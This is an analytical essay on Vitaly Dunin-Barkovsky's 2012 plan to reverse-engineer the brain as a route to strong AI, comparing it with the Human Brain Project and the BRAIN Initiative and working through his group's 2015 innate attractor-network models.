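# Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky on reverse-engineering the brain as a path to strong AI

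## Who Dunin-Barkovsky is and why he turned to the brain

Vitaly Dunin-Barkovsky is a Russian physicist who has worked since the 1970s on the theory of neural networks, mainly on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. In 2012 he proposed building strong AI by working out how the human brain works and reproducing its mechanisms. At the time he was a professor with a doctorate in physical and mathematical sciences, and headed the neuroinformatics department at the Center for Optical-Neural Technologies, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Analysis in Moscow. Russian researchers use "neuroinformatics" to cover both artificial neural networks and the theory of living ones. Tuchina (2012), in *Международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»*, a report on a futurist congress in Moscow, also introduces him as founder and honorary president of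 the Russian Association of Neuroinformatics. He publishes in English as Witali L. Dunin-Barkowski.

### From the cerebellum to the whole brain

Many physicists took up neural networks in the mid-1980s, and Dunin-Barkovsky was one of the people who explained the subject to them. In February 1986 he addressed a joint session of two physics divisions of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In the printed summary, *Multineuronal Structures* (1986), he gave a practical reason for the new interest. Electronic circuits had caught up with the brain in elementary operations per second per cubic centimetre, yet they still did worse at many information-processing tasks. Theorists had also found memory circuits of 1,000 to 100,000 neuron-like elements that behaved almost deterministically, although their wiring was random, and that kept working when damaged.

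His main example of theory and experiment helping each other was the cerebellum. Its principal neurons, the Purkinje cells, each receive up to half a million connections from small granule cells. Each also receives one very strong connection from a climbing fibre, whose parent cell lies outside the cerebellum. In 1969 the British theorist David Marr proposed that the climbing fibre acts as a teacher, training the Purkinje cell to respond to the granule cells that fire at the same time as the fibre. This wiring closely resembles the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early machine for classifying patterns. In his 2010 lecture *Theory of Cerebellum*, Dunin-Barkovsky remarked that one looks copied from the other.

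In 1976 he thought of a way to test Marr's idea without training an animal. One climbing-fibre cell serves several Purkinje cells, about seven in a rat. If the climbing fibre determines which granule cells influence a Purkinje cell, two Purkinje cells served by the same climbing-fibre cell should have learned alike, and their ordinary impulses should rise and fall together. Finding such pairs took more than twenty years. He worked with L. N. Podladchikova and colleagues on guinea pigs, and 14 of 255 paired recordings from the cerebellum met the criteria. In only one pair, the team could identify both ordinary impulses and those triggered by the climbing fibre in both cells. The expected correlation did not appear, but one pair is too few to refute a theory. In the lecture he concluded that Marr had been right in general but wrong about many details. For example, the connections change when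 the climbing fibre is silent as well as when it fires. He thought the basic principles of the cerebellum were now understood, though he conceded in the same text that researchers still had no generally accepted account of how it works.

So when he turned to the whole brain, he had worked on one unusually regular structure, and getting that far with it had taken forty years. In the lecture he also gave a clue to his ambitions by praising Jeff Hawkins, the American computer designer, for daring a "frontal attack" on building an artificial mind, though he corrected Hawkins's view that the cerebellum has nothing to do with intelligence. A year later he put brain reverse engineering in the title of a conference paper, *Data Formats in Multineuronal Systems and Brain Reverse Engineering* (Dunin-Barkowski, 2011).

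### What he proposed to build, and for whom

Strong AI means AI with the general abilities of a human mind. Dunin-Barkovsky uses the term interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher David Dubrovsky, who co-chaired the academic council that hosted the 2012 seminar, similarly describes AGI in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (2021) as a system that approaches the functional capacities of natural intelligence.

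Reverse-engineering the brain means working out how its mechanisms operate well enough to build an artificial system that uses them. MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* describes the method as working backwards from measurements of the functioning system to models of how it works. Whole brain emulation instead aims to copy one particular brain in detail into a computer, and the copy might run without anyone understanding why. AI can also be loosely inspired by the brain. The perceptron, for example, borrowed the idea of adjustable connections between simple units but left out most of the biology, and its designer did not have to show that brains compute that way.

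Brette (2013) pointed out in *What is computational neuroscience?* that the phrase "reverse engineering" treats evolution as an engineer whose plans we have lost. He added that all scientists work out mechanisms by observation, so the analogy must imply something more. It may imply that the brain has a design that someone could recover and reuse. Dunin-Barkovsky needed that to be true, and others shared his hope. *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008) reports that a panel convened by the US National Academy of Engineering had put reverse-engineering the brain on its list of great challenges for the century.

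The Russia 2045 movement, which the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011, backed him. It aimed to use technology to extend human life, even to immortality. Its "Avatar" programme began with a humanoid robot that a person would control through a brain–computer interface. Later stages were a life-support system for a brain removed from its body, an artificial carrier for personality and consciousness, and finally a hologram-like body. Dunin-Barkovsky presented the brain project at the movement's congress in February 2012, and the movement housed it in a laboratory named after David Marr.

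The two aims only partly overlap. A movement that wants to preserve individual people needs something like emulation. Tuchina reports that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described this at the same congress, proposing a detailed model of one person's brain, with backup copies. Dunin-Barkovsky offered a general scheme of how brains work, which might well help with the artificial carrier but would not preserve any particular person.

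### The argument of June 2012

He argued for the project at a seminar at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow on 13 June 2012. Much of his short abstract, *К вопросу об обратном конструировании мозга* ("On the question of reverse-engineering the brain") (Dunin-Barkovsky, 2012), explains why he wanted to recruit physicists.

Dunin-Barkovsky distinguishes two routes to strong AI. In the first, which he calls purely synthetic, programmers and knowledge engineers try to create systems as intelligent as themselves. His project takes the second, in which researchers analyse the mechanisms of the human brain in detail and reproduce them artificially.

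Understanding those mechanisms is "essentially" a highly complex engineering problem. Nobody can predict which field the difficulties will come from, and narrow specialists cannot cope with such problems.

The work will require no fundamentally new mathematical theories, so at this stage the project has no need of professional mathematicians.

Physics underlies all engineering, so there is hope that broadly trained physicists will be the most useful people to have. They need no prior knowledge of neuroscience beyond a general education. Physicists have also made many of the fundamental discoveries in physiology, and Dunin-Barkovsky names Helmholtz, Hodgkin and Huxley, Crick, Brindley, Marr and Hopfield.

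He adds that physiologists have become too pessimistic to do the job. One of his examples is a *Scientific American* column by Stuart Firestein, then head of biology at Columbia University. In Dunin-Barkovsky's reading, Firestein doesn't understand most scientific papers or try to, and recommends a kind of bold ignorance in choosing what to study. Dunin-Barkovsky says physicists work in the opposite spirit.

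Dunin-Barkovsky doesn't argue that the first route must fail. He states the two routes, cites a 2008 volume on AGI and his own 2010 chapter "Нейроинформатика в России и мире" ("Neuroinformatics in Russia and the world"), and says which route the project belongs to. His 1986 remark about electronics comes closest to a reason: if circuits match the brain in operations and still perform worse, the brain does something worth learning. That is a fair motive for studying brains, but it does not show that programmers will never find the same trick or a better one. He also leaves out a third route, systems that acquire their abilities by training on data rather than from knowledge engineers or detailed brain analysis. He moved towards that option himself in later years.

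The case for physicists is weaker than it looks. Crick and Hopfield trained in physics, but Helmholtz qualified as a physician, and Hodgkin, Huxley and Brindley were physiologists by profession. Marr, whose name was on the laboratory door, read mathematics at Cambridge, so he is an odd example for a project that had no use for mathematicians. Perhaps they all thought like physicists, but a list of successes is poor evidence without some idea of how many physicists studied the brain and failed. Dunin-Barkovsky's own teacher commented on that question.

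### Gelfand, Arshavsky and the missing mathematics

Israel Gelfand, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, organised a seminar on neurophysiology in the late 1950s and set up two research groups a few years later. Yuri Arshavsky worked with him for about thirty years and was also Dunin-Barkovsky's mentor in physiology. In *Gelfand on mathematics and neurophysiology*, Arshavsky recalls that many mathematicians, physicists and engineers entered the field at that time, expecting information theory, automata theory and computer models to reveal the mechanism of the mind. Gelfand became more disappointed as he went deeper into the field.

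According to Arshavsky, Gelfand argued that modern mathematics developed alongside physics and engineering, which deal with far simpler processes than those in a nervous system. Modellers therefore tend to simplify the biology until existing mathematics fits. He thought good models were especially dangerous, because researchers are tempted to push the starting assumptions well past the point where they hold. He also thought that the language of electrical impulses and connections would never be enough to describe cognition, because the neurons at the highest levels of the brain are complex and have functions of their own. He used to ask the young electrophysiologists whether they really believed that a neuron had only electrical potentials and no "soul".

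Dunin-Barkovsky reported this view fairly in the abstract, noting that Arshavsky and the academician M. V. Ugryumov fully agreed with it. He replied that such estimates directly contradict his team's "symbol of faith", the Russian expression for a creed. This reply is candid, but it doesn't answer them. His team meant to have a working scheme of the brain by January 2016, so it had to believe that the mathematics was ready, whether or not it was.

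He could have said more, because his own work on the cerebellum bears on the point. In the model he set out in the 2010 lecture, the strength σᵢ of the connection from granule cell *i* to a Purkinje cell changes according to the rule

dσᵢ/dt = ε · ξ(t − tⱼ) · eᵢ(t)

Here ε sets the pace of change, tⱼ is the time of the climbing fibre's latest impulse, and eᵢ reflects how active the granule cell has recently been. The function ξ is negative for roughly the first 20 milliseconds after that impulse and positive afterwards, and the two parts cancel at about one second. If outside signals make the climbing-fibre cell fire more than once a second, the negative part of ξ outweighs the positive part and the connections weaken, so the Purkinje cell fires less. An intermediate group of cells then inhibits the climbing-fibre cell more strongly, and its firing slows again. In simulations, the Purkinje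 cell eventually produced a signal that cancelled every fluctuation in the outside input.

The model needs only the calculus that a physics student knows, which gives the premise some support. It also partly supports Gelfand's point about language. The model became unstable when Dunin-Barkovsky let learning depend on the fast electrical effect of a granule cell's impulse, and became stable when he used a slower chemical trace inside the connection. So the inside of the cell mattered, but one extra variable was enough to represent it. The abstract does not address the objection Gelfand would presumably have raised, that a regular circuit best known for its part in movement is the easy case, and that an attractive model of it is just the sort of thing that misleads people about thought.

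### Can anyone take a brain apart?

The Leipzig computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen raised a more radical objection at about the same time. Gelfand thought the right mathematics did not exist yet, but Schierwagen (2012) argues in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* that no mathematics will help, because the method rests on a false assumption. He was criticizing two large projects of the day, Blue Brain and SyNAPSE, but his argument would also apply to Dunin-Barkovsky's.

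The assumption is what the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. Engineers can then study the parts one at a time. They split an ability into sub-abilities and find the physical component responsible for each, then reverse the process, combining the components to reproduce the ability.

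Schierwagen argues that both halves of reverse engineering, taking the brain apart and putting it back together, must fail. A brain function may involve many regions, each of which may serve several functions. Neuroscientists have found neither a standard column repeated across the cortex nor a basic function that every column computes, though they had hoped for both. Inferring a circuit's internal organisation from its activity is also mathematically ill-posed, because many different organisations can produce the same behaviour. Schierwagen borrows the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's claim that truly complex systems contain loops of mutual dependence, which no algorithm can fully capture and which an investigator destroys by cutting the system up.

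A defender of reverse-engineering has several replies. The evidence about columns counts against one proposal for dividing the cortex but leaves other divisions open. The claim of necessity comes from Rosen, and Schierwagen asserts, without demonstrating it, that the brain belongs to the class of non-decomposable systems. He also presents decomposability as a matter of degree, so some parts of the brain may be more decomposable than others. The best example, oddly, comes from Gelfand's circle. Gelfand and his student Mikhail Tsetlin suggested that the brain controls movement through fairly autonomous subsystems, to which higher levels send only general commands. Arshavsky recounts that this idea led colleagues to an area in the cat's brain stem where simple electrical stimulation produces well-coordinated walking or running, depending on its strength, even after surgeons have removed the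 hemispheres.

Modules in the cerebellum share some of their cells, so each one receives interference from the rest. Dunin-Barkovsky estimated that this noise is about as strong as the signal. In his simulations, a Purkinje cell still learned its signal when the noise was three times as strong, even though the estimated level already looks hopeless by Simon's standard. Dunin-Barkovsky's estimate assumes that different modules carry unrelated signals. He called this a very strong assumption, and real modules may well violate it.

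Later theory partly supports each side. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) formalise the task and prove that, under certain assumptions, it is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can carry it out for every possible system. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, which limits what can be decided about the behaviour of an arbitrary program. They also show that an investigator can succeed with some standard systems, given a definite statement of the desired behaviour. Their general result does not settle whether the brain is one of the tractable cases.

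Someone who only wants strong AI does not need the brain's actual organisation, since any organisation with the same abilities will do. This answers Schierwagen's point about ill-posed problems, but it creates a difficulty for Dunin-Barkovsky. If many designs would work, he needs a reason for thinking the brain's is easier to find than the others.

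## The 2012 project beside the Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative

In his 2012 abstract, Dunin-Barkovsky said two features set the project apart. Its small team promised to work out the brain's design quickly, and it would rely as far as possible on human effort, in a "collective brainstorm" on the problem of mind. He was recruiting 21 physicists for it. He expected to have a scheme of how the brain works that could be implemented artificially by January 2016, about three and a half years later.

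The abstract contains no plan for experiments and no intermediate goals. Dunin-Barkovsky did not explain why the team should have 21 members, or how to tell whether a scheme was fit for implementation. A block diagram of the main brain regions might meet a loose standard, but a strict one would require circuits that an engineer could build and that then did something intelligent.

### What became of the team

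The project was still running a year later, in June 2013, when the Russia 2045 movement held its second congress at Lincoln Center in New York. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and the movement's science director, reviewed the congress for a Russian journal with Tuchina, who had also covered the Moscow congress. In *О новой стратегии развития человечества* ("On a new strategy for the development of humanity"), Koene and Tuchina (2013) wrote that the movement was financing the project, by then called ReBrain.2045. Dunin-Barkovsky appeared as head of an "internet laboratory", with a member of its staff, Ksenia Solovyeva. According to the review, the group had already formulated the main principles by which the cortex and the cerebellum process information. This is a very large claim, and the review does not list the principles. The target for 2016 was now a basic set of data for building a working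 prototype of an artificial human brain.

The project's schedule was short even compared with the bold forecasts of the congress's speakers on whole brain emulation, who promised results within two or three decades.

Koene's longer English version, *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, described the project as theoretical work done with "early funding" from the movement. The phrase doesn't show whether the funding continued. The abstract and the two reviews don't give a budget or the number of the 21 physicists who joined, and Dunin-Barkovsky doesn't compare his project with the large European and American programmes in any of them.

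The next sign of progress is an August 2015 paper by Dunin-Barkovsky and three co-authors, *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing* (Solovyeva, Karandashev and colleagues, 2015). It presents a model of how some circuits might form before any learning. A grant to Dunin-Barkovsky from the Russian Foundation for Basic Research paid for part of the work, and the acknowledgements do not mention Russia 2045. Near the end, the paper says there was "still a long way to go" before anyone discovered new principles and applied them in artificial minds. It does not refer to the January 2016 deadline, but the remark, made five months beforehand, amounts to conceding that the deadline would be missed.

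### A brain in a supercomputer

In June 2012, the month of the Moscow seminar, the neuroscientist Henry Markram set out a rival plan in *Scientific American*. Markram (2012) wanted to simulate the brain on supercomputers, and the simulation might represent the whole brain by 2020. Researchers could use it in place of a real brain, for example to study autism or test drugs. He also hoped it would show engineers how to make more powerful computers.

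Markram also called his work reverse engineering, but in a different sense. When an interviewer in Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains* asked whether he didn't need to understand the brain before he could simulate it, Markram answered that the simulation was how he would come to understand it. To learn what a protein does in a whole brain, a researcher has to put it into one, change it, take it out and see what happens. His earlier project, Blue Brain, therefore began by collecting and standardising all the data, whereas Dunin-Barkovsky wanted to work out the principles first and build afterwards.

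The European Union chose Markram's plan. According to Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*, the Human Brain Project announced in late January 2013 that it had secured a billion-euro package for ten years. More than 150 institutions were to take part, according to the magazine's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*. In an interview published by EBRAINS, which now runs the project's research infrastructure, its chief executive Pawel Swieboda said the initial commitments came to just over €1 billion, half of it from the European Commission.

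Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* reported as early as 2013 that many scientists thought the method would fail, or would produce a simulation no easier to understand than the brain. They also feared that a grant of that size would make all of neuroscience follow one man's vision. Markram replied that simulation-based research was inevitable. In July 2014, more than 100 researchers wrote to the Commission that the project was badly conceived and managed. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* describes the field as polarised. The organisers resisted at first, then cut the budget and brought in new managers.

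The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts its final size at about 500 scientists and €600 million, well short of the original billion. The project's own account of its work includes network models fitted to individual patients, software for simulating the brain at scales from molecules to the whole organ, and a shared computing network. In Henry (2025), a survey of the large brain programmes, a former director of a French biology institute judges that these programmes have mainly produced brain atlases.

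Nobody in the project built the digital human brain that Markram had described. The best-known simulation from his laboratory appeared in the journal *Cell* in October 2015, three months before Dunin-Barkovsky's deadline. It reconstructed about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

Markram has since moved closer to Dunin-Barkovsky's goal. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, published around the Davos meeting of January 2026, he discusses using forty years of brain research to develop artificial general intelligence.

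If the Human Brain Project employed 500 scientists throughout its ten years, it spent about €120,000 per scientist per year, including computers. At that rate, Dunin-Barkovsky's full team of 21 physicists would have needed roughly €9 million up to January 2016, or 1.5 per cent of what the Human Brain Project spent. This is only a rough estimate because his actual budget is unknown, but it shows that his project would have been cheap even at European prices.

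### Tools before theories

American planners started from what neuroscientists could not yet measure. In February 2013 the *New York Times* reported a plan to spend perhaps billions of dollars on recording large groups of brain cells and working out what they do. President Obama announced the Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative on 2 April. Physics Today's *The brain is big science* (2013) contrasts the initiative's emphasis on new experimental tools with the European emphasis on modelling and computing. The initiative had $110 million of federal money for fiscal year 2014, with $50 million from the military research agency DARPA, $40 million from the National Institutes of Health, and $20 million from the National Science Foundation.

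The BRAIN Initiative had no single model to finish and no deadline for explaining the brain, so it could not fail in the way the other two projects could. Its planners were also closer to the outlook of senior neuroscientists. Torsten Wiesel, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on vision, said in 1998 that scientists needed "at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain.

One American programme did share Dunin-Barkovsky's interest in AI. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded studies of the cortex in the hope of finding better machine-learning methods. Popular Science's *The U.S. Government Is Betting $28 Million* describes the Harvard part of this effort as a "moonshot" that would set aside earlier attempts to understand the brain and start afresh. Dunin-Barkovsky could have described his own project in much the same way, but the Harvard researchers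 began by measuring brain tissue.

Henry says the American programme is ending, like the European one, while programmes in Japan and China continue. He says the American programme's main public result is the work of a network that catalogues the brain's cell types. Some related work has also lost funding for political reasons. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the Trump administration cancelled two grants, together worth more than $4 million, for mapping the connections of the mouse brain. The teams were developing methods that could eventually map a human brain. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the wider cancellations at Harvard were unlawful.

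| | David Marr Laboratory | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A scheme of the brain for building strong AI | A computer simulation of the human brain | Better tools for studying brains |
| Method | Collective thinking by physicists | Combining data in supercomputer models | Grants for new experimental methods |
| Staff | 21 planned, number hired unknown | About 500 scientists | Separate teams in many laboratories |
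| Money | Early funding from Russia 2045, sum unknown | Just over €1 billion planned, about €600 million in the end | $110 million of federal money in fiscal 2014 |
| Deadline | January 2016 | Ten years, ending in 2023 | No date for explaining the brain |
| Result | "Still a long way to go" in August 2015 | Atlases and shared computing services | Mainly atlases of brain cells |

### Was thinking the bottleneck?

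Dunin-Barkovsky's plan made sense only if neuroscientists already had most of the facts they needed and lacked people to think them through. Since 2012, others have collected far more facts, mostly as connectomes, or maps of the connections between neurons.

In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of a human brain, containing about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The same year, the FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium, which began under the IARPA programme, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons while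 the mouse was alive.

Forecasts about brain maps have also been optimistic, though some have held up. Koene and Tuchina told Russian readers in 2013 that a project to analyse and emulate an insect's nervous system would be carried out by 2018. In his English version, Koene said only that it would be feasible to start on the fruit fly by then. Researchers published electron-microscope images of a whole fly brain in 2018, and the finished map followed in 2024.

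Mapping a complete mouse brain would be far harder. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons would require twenty electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Checking the computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, so proofreading would account for at least 95 per cent of the total. Neither Dunin-Barkovsky nor Markram had emphasized this bottleneck.

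The maps contain things that no team of physicists was likely to deduce. Jeff Lichtman, who led the Harvard side of the human map, defends descriptive work in FMAI Hub's *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*. He compares it to Darwin's work and to astronomy with space telescopes, where researchers look first and then have to explain what they observed instead of what they hoped to observe. His team found new types of neuron, and also very rare, extremely powerful connections that it had not expected. Nobody yet knows how much these connections matter. A scheme of the cortex drawn up in 2016 would have left them out, and would have been wrong if they turn out to be important.

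The fruit fly gives stronger evidence against the bet. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the new map to model the entire fly brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Theorists had used this kind of neuron for decades, and Dunin-Barkovsky's group used it in 2015. With the real connections in place, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting food and feeding. The mathematics was old and simple, as Dunin-Barkovsky had said it would be, but the researchers could not have made those predictions without the map.

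Other cases suggest that a map is not enough. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. Researchers were still working on how its brain, body and surroundings fit together in 2024, when Zhao and colleagues published an integrated simulation of all three. In 2026, *The Verge* ran an article headed "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites both works. In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, a panel recorded in 2025, one speaker guessed that neuroscientists would struggle to read any memories out of a mouse brain even if they had its whole connectome.

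This seems to support Dunin-Barkovsky, but only partly. The worm's diagram shows which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly they act on one another or what chemical signals pass between them outside those connections. Part of what researchers lack is therefore a different kind of data. A good theorist might identify which measurements to make, but that is a more modest job than the one Dunin-Barkovsky gave his physicists.

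Large simulations offer him firmer support. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a platform that can run networks of spiking neurons on the scale of a human brain, with up to trillions of adjustable parameters. Its developers fitted the model to brain scans of a person doing a visual task, then measured how closely the simulated signals matched the real ones across the cortex. With so many parameters and such coarse scans, a good match is weak evidence that the simulated circuits are right. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners focused instead on biological detail, simulating a mouse's entire cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. Neither system has the general abilities of a mind. As the critics had warned in 2013, their builders achieved impressive scale without the scheme Dunin-Barkovsky was looking for.

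His own project is a poor test of the idea because, if he never hired most of the 21 physicists, its failure shows little about what a full team could have done. The failure does count against his schedule, which he set without any published estimate of how many principles remained to be found or how long each would take.

Dunin-Barkovsky still made some use of experiments. In the 2015 paper, Solovyeva and colleagues listed tracing connections in microscope slices among the ways to understand neural circuits, alongside theory. They wrote that a newer method based on molecular engineering seemed to simplify the task. Their model also depended on laboratory evidence that many connections in the cortex are innate, and one of the two studies they cited for this came from Markram's group.

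## The circuit principles he wanted to find, and the 2015 model

Engineers build very different machines from a limited stock of standard circuits, such as amplifiers and memory cells. Neuroscientists long believed that brains work in a similar way, and Dunin-Barkovsky built his programme on that belief. He set it out most clearly in the 2015 paper, which he wrote with Ksenia Solovyeva, Iakov Karandashev and Alex Zhavoronkov. They hoped that the brain used a large but not huge number of circuit principles, perhaps fewer than 1,000. Researchers could then reverse-engineer the brain by finding them all, one by one.

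A principle in this sense is a type of circuit, together with an account of what it does. A connectome of one of the paper's networks, which has 300 neurons, would need an entry for each of 44,850 pairs, but the group produced all the connections from a short rule, a few numbers and a random draw. Anyone who had only the connectome would first have to find a helpful order in which to list the neurons, because the table of connections looks random in most orders. However, the rule doesn't specify which neuron ended up doing what, and Shiu and colleagues' predictions about the fly depended on that information.

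The figure of 1,000 is a hope that no calculation supports. The group did not define how different two circuits must be to count as separate principles, or explain how to tell when the set was complete. Their paper covers two kinds of circuit, and Dunin-Barkovsky had been publishing on one of them since 1984. Thirty years on one family of circuits was a discouraging pace if hundreds more remained.

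The paper also compares the brain to a clock. Masao Ito, a Japanese authority on the cerebellum, had remarked that people study a machine so they can take it apart and put it back together in working order, and he thought brain research should have the same purpose. For centuries the most sophisticated machines were mechanical clocks. Dunin-Barkovsky's group extended the comparison by proposing the name "Clock-Brain Machinery" for circuits in which activity cycles through a closed loop of states. One full cycle resembles the turn of a gear wheel, and connected loops would resemble a gear train. The group admitted that readers might take this as allegory and that it would not cover everything a brain does. The comparison also assumes that the brain can be divided into separate parts, which Schierwagen denied.

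### Wiring a memory before any learning

The wheels are attractor networks, in which neurons excite and inhibit one another until their activity settles into one of a set of stable patterns. If the starting state resembles a stable pattern, the network usually ends in that pattern, so it can serve as a memory that restores a damaged or noisy cue. John Hopfield made such networks famous in 1982, though the group credits David Marr with an earlier version.

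In Hopfield's network, neurons that are often active together strengthen their mutual connections, so the network must be exposed to a pattern before it can store it. Solovyeva and her co-authors wanted stable patterns that exist before any learning, consistent with the evidence for innate connections in the cortex. They proposed that molecular markers, which are chemical labels on neurons, determine which neurons connect.

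Their rule starts with *M* classes of marker and *L* markers in each class. They distribute the markers randomly over *N* neurons, so that each neuron carries *q* = *M* × *L* / *N* markers, all from different classes. Two neurons excite each other if they share a class.

Take 12 neurons and six classes of four markers each. Every neuron then carries 6 × 4 / 12 = 2 markers. One possible draw is:

| Marker class | Neurons that carry it |
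|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 2, 5, 8, 9 |
| D | 6, 8, 10, 11 |
| E | 3, 9, 10, 12 |
| F | 4, 7, 11, 12 |

If the four neurons of class A are active, each receives excitation from the other three. Neuron 5 shares class B with neuron 1 and class C with neuron 2, so it receives two inputs, as do neurons 7, 9 and 12. Neurons 6, 8, 10 and 11 receive only one each. If a neuron needs three inputs to fire, the four active neurons keep one another firing and the other eight stay silent. The same holds for the other five classes, so the network has six stable patterns without any learning.

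With this threshold, the state in which all 12 neurons fire would also be stable, so a useful network needs some limit on total activity. In some simulations the group let only the *L* most excited neurons fire, and in others they added inhibition.

The toy network works by a margin of a single input, but larger networks can have a wider margin. With 300 neurons and 100 classes of 20 markers, each active neuron receives 19 inputs from its own pattern, while by the group's formula a silent neuron receives about seven on average. The margin shrinks as patterns are added. In simulations with 20 active neurons, Solovyeva and colleagues found that the patterns remained stable up to roughly (*N*/*L*)² patterns, or 225 for 300 neurons.

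Learning and markers lead to similar tables of connections. A designer who trains a network chooses its patterns, but nobody knows in advance which neurons the markers will group together. A pattern formed by markers also has no meaning until outside connections link it to an event in the world.

### The noise test

The group tested whether those outside connections could be learned, using the network of 300 neurons with 100 stable patterns of 20 active neurons each. Each input was a list of 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 and reached the neurons through connections of random strength. The 20 most excited neurons fired, and the network settled into one of its stable patterns. If an earlier input had already led to that pattern, the group drew a new input, and they continued until each pattern had its own input.

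Then they added noise to the inputs. At first the attractor network made the effects of noise worse, because noise could tip it into an entirely different pattern. To correct this, the group compared the neurons that fired at first with those active after the network had settled. If a neuron had started firing late, they added the input to the strengths of its incoming connections, and if it had stopped firing, they subtracted the input. The settled pattern thus served as the training target. After fewer than 50 rounds, the network kept producing the right pattern with noise of up to 50 per cent. A comparison set of neurons with no connections among themselves lacked this resistance to noise.

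The comparison gives the attractor network an advantage. Unconnected neurons have no settling phase, so under this rule their first and final states are the same and training has nothing to correct. As expected, the group found that training hardly changed them. A fairer comparison would have used an outside teacher to supply the unconnected neurons with the right answers. Even so, the test supports a claim that the marker idea depends on, which is that patterns that arise by chance can become reliable labels for inputs.

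### Nine hundred states from three hundred neurons

Isolated patterns suit separate items such as faces, but a direction changes smoothly, so a network that represents it needs stable states that lie close together. The Japanese theorist Shun-ichi Amari described such a network in 1977. Its neurons lie along a line, excite their near neighbours and inhibit more distant ones. A "bump" of active neurons can then rest anywhere along the line. If the line closes into a circle, the network is a ring attractor.

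In Amari's network, the physical distance between neurons determines their connections. Solovyeva and colleagues used the distance between markers instead. They numbered 900 markers, treated them as a ring with number 900 next to number 1, and distributed them at random over 300 neurons, three to each. Markers on the same neuron had to be more than 80 places apart. Two neurons excited each other if they had markers fewer than 12 places apart, and otherwise inhibited each other. Neurons with neighbouring markers could therefore be anywhere in the tissue. On average, 15 neurons were active at a time.

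To count the stable states, the group made the neurons tire. A neuron's threshold rose with its recent activity, so the bump kept sliding to the next state. It returned to its starting point after 1,225 time steps. Over short intervals, an average of 1.47 neurons switched on or off per step, which gives a total for the cycle of

1,225 × 1.47 ≈ 1,800.

This is twice the number of markers. Each move to a neighbouring state takes two switches, because one neuron at the back of the bump falls silent and another at the front starts firing. The activity therefore passed through 1,800 / 2 = 900 states, three per neuron.

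The network can have more states than neurons because each neuron joins the bump at three different places on the ring. Two distant states may therefore share a neuron by chance. With *k* markers per neuron, the number of neurons that differ between two such states should average about 2*L*(1 − (*k* − 1)*L*/*M*). With *L* = 15, *k* = 3 and *M* = 900, this comes to 29.0. The simulation gave 29.06, which further supports the group's account of the ring.

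The ring breaks down when each neuron has too many markers. With six per neuron, the activity still ran through the states in order, but with seven or eight it jumped to distant parts of the ring and reversed direction. Solovyeva and colleagues also used a stricter test, which required five random networks to all complete perfect cycles. Under that test, networks of 300 neurons could hold up to five markers per neuron, and networks of 1,200 could hold up to 21. Those limits correspond to 1,500 and 25,200 states, so four times as many neurons gave almost 17 times as many states. The group's formula overestimated these limits, predicting 7.7 and 28 markers per neuron.

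The ring, too, needs connections from outside before its states mean anything. The group connected it at random to receptors that each responded to a range of directions, such as the directions an animal's head can face. After each input, they slightly adjusted the connections to fit the state the network had settled into. After training, 1,000 successive directions activated successive states round the ring, with some irregularities. When they built two independent rings into the same neurons, training attached the directions to only one of them, at random. The result is more a demonstration than a measurement, because they stopped training when the table of connections looked orderly to the eye.

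Most of these simulations used neurons that are simply on or off, but the sliding bump also worked when the group repeated it with 600 neurons that fire electrical impulses. To make the gear wheel of their clock, they then made the excitation one-way, from higher-numbered markers to lower-numbered ones. This produced a wave that ran round the ring at a speed that depended on the neurons' thresholds.

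### A limit on what one network can represent

A ring represents one variable. For networks that represent several, the group derived the bound

*d* ≤ log(*N*²/*L*) / log(*l*),

where *d* is the number of variables, *N* the number of neurons, *L* the number active at once, and *l* the number of values that the network can distinguish for each variable.

A grid of *d* variables with *l* values each needs *l*ᵈ stable states. Each neuron can take part at many places on the grid, but it needs connections to its neighbours at every one, and it cannot connect to more neurons than the network contains. If a neighbourhood is about as large as a bump, this limits the network to roughly *N*²/*L* states.

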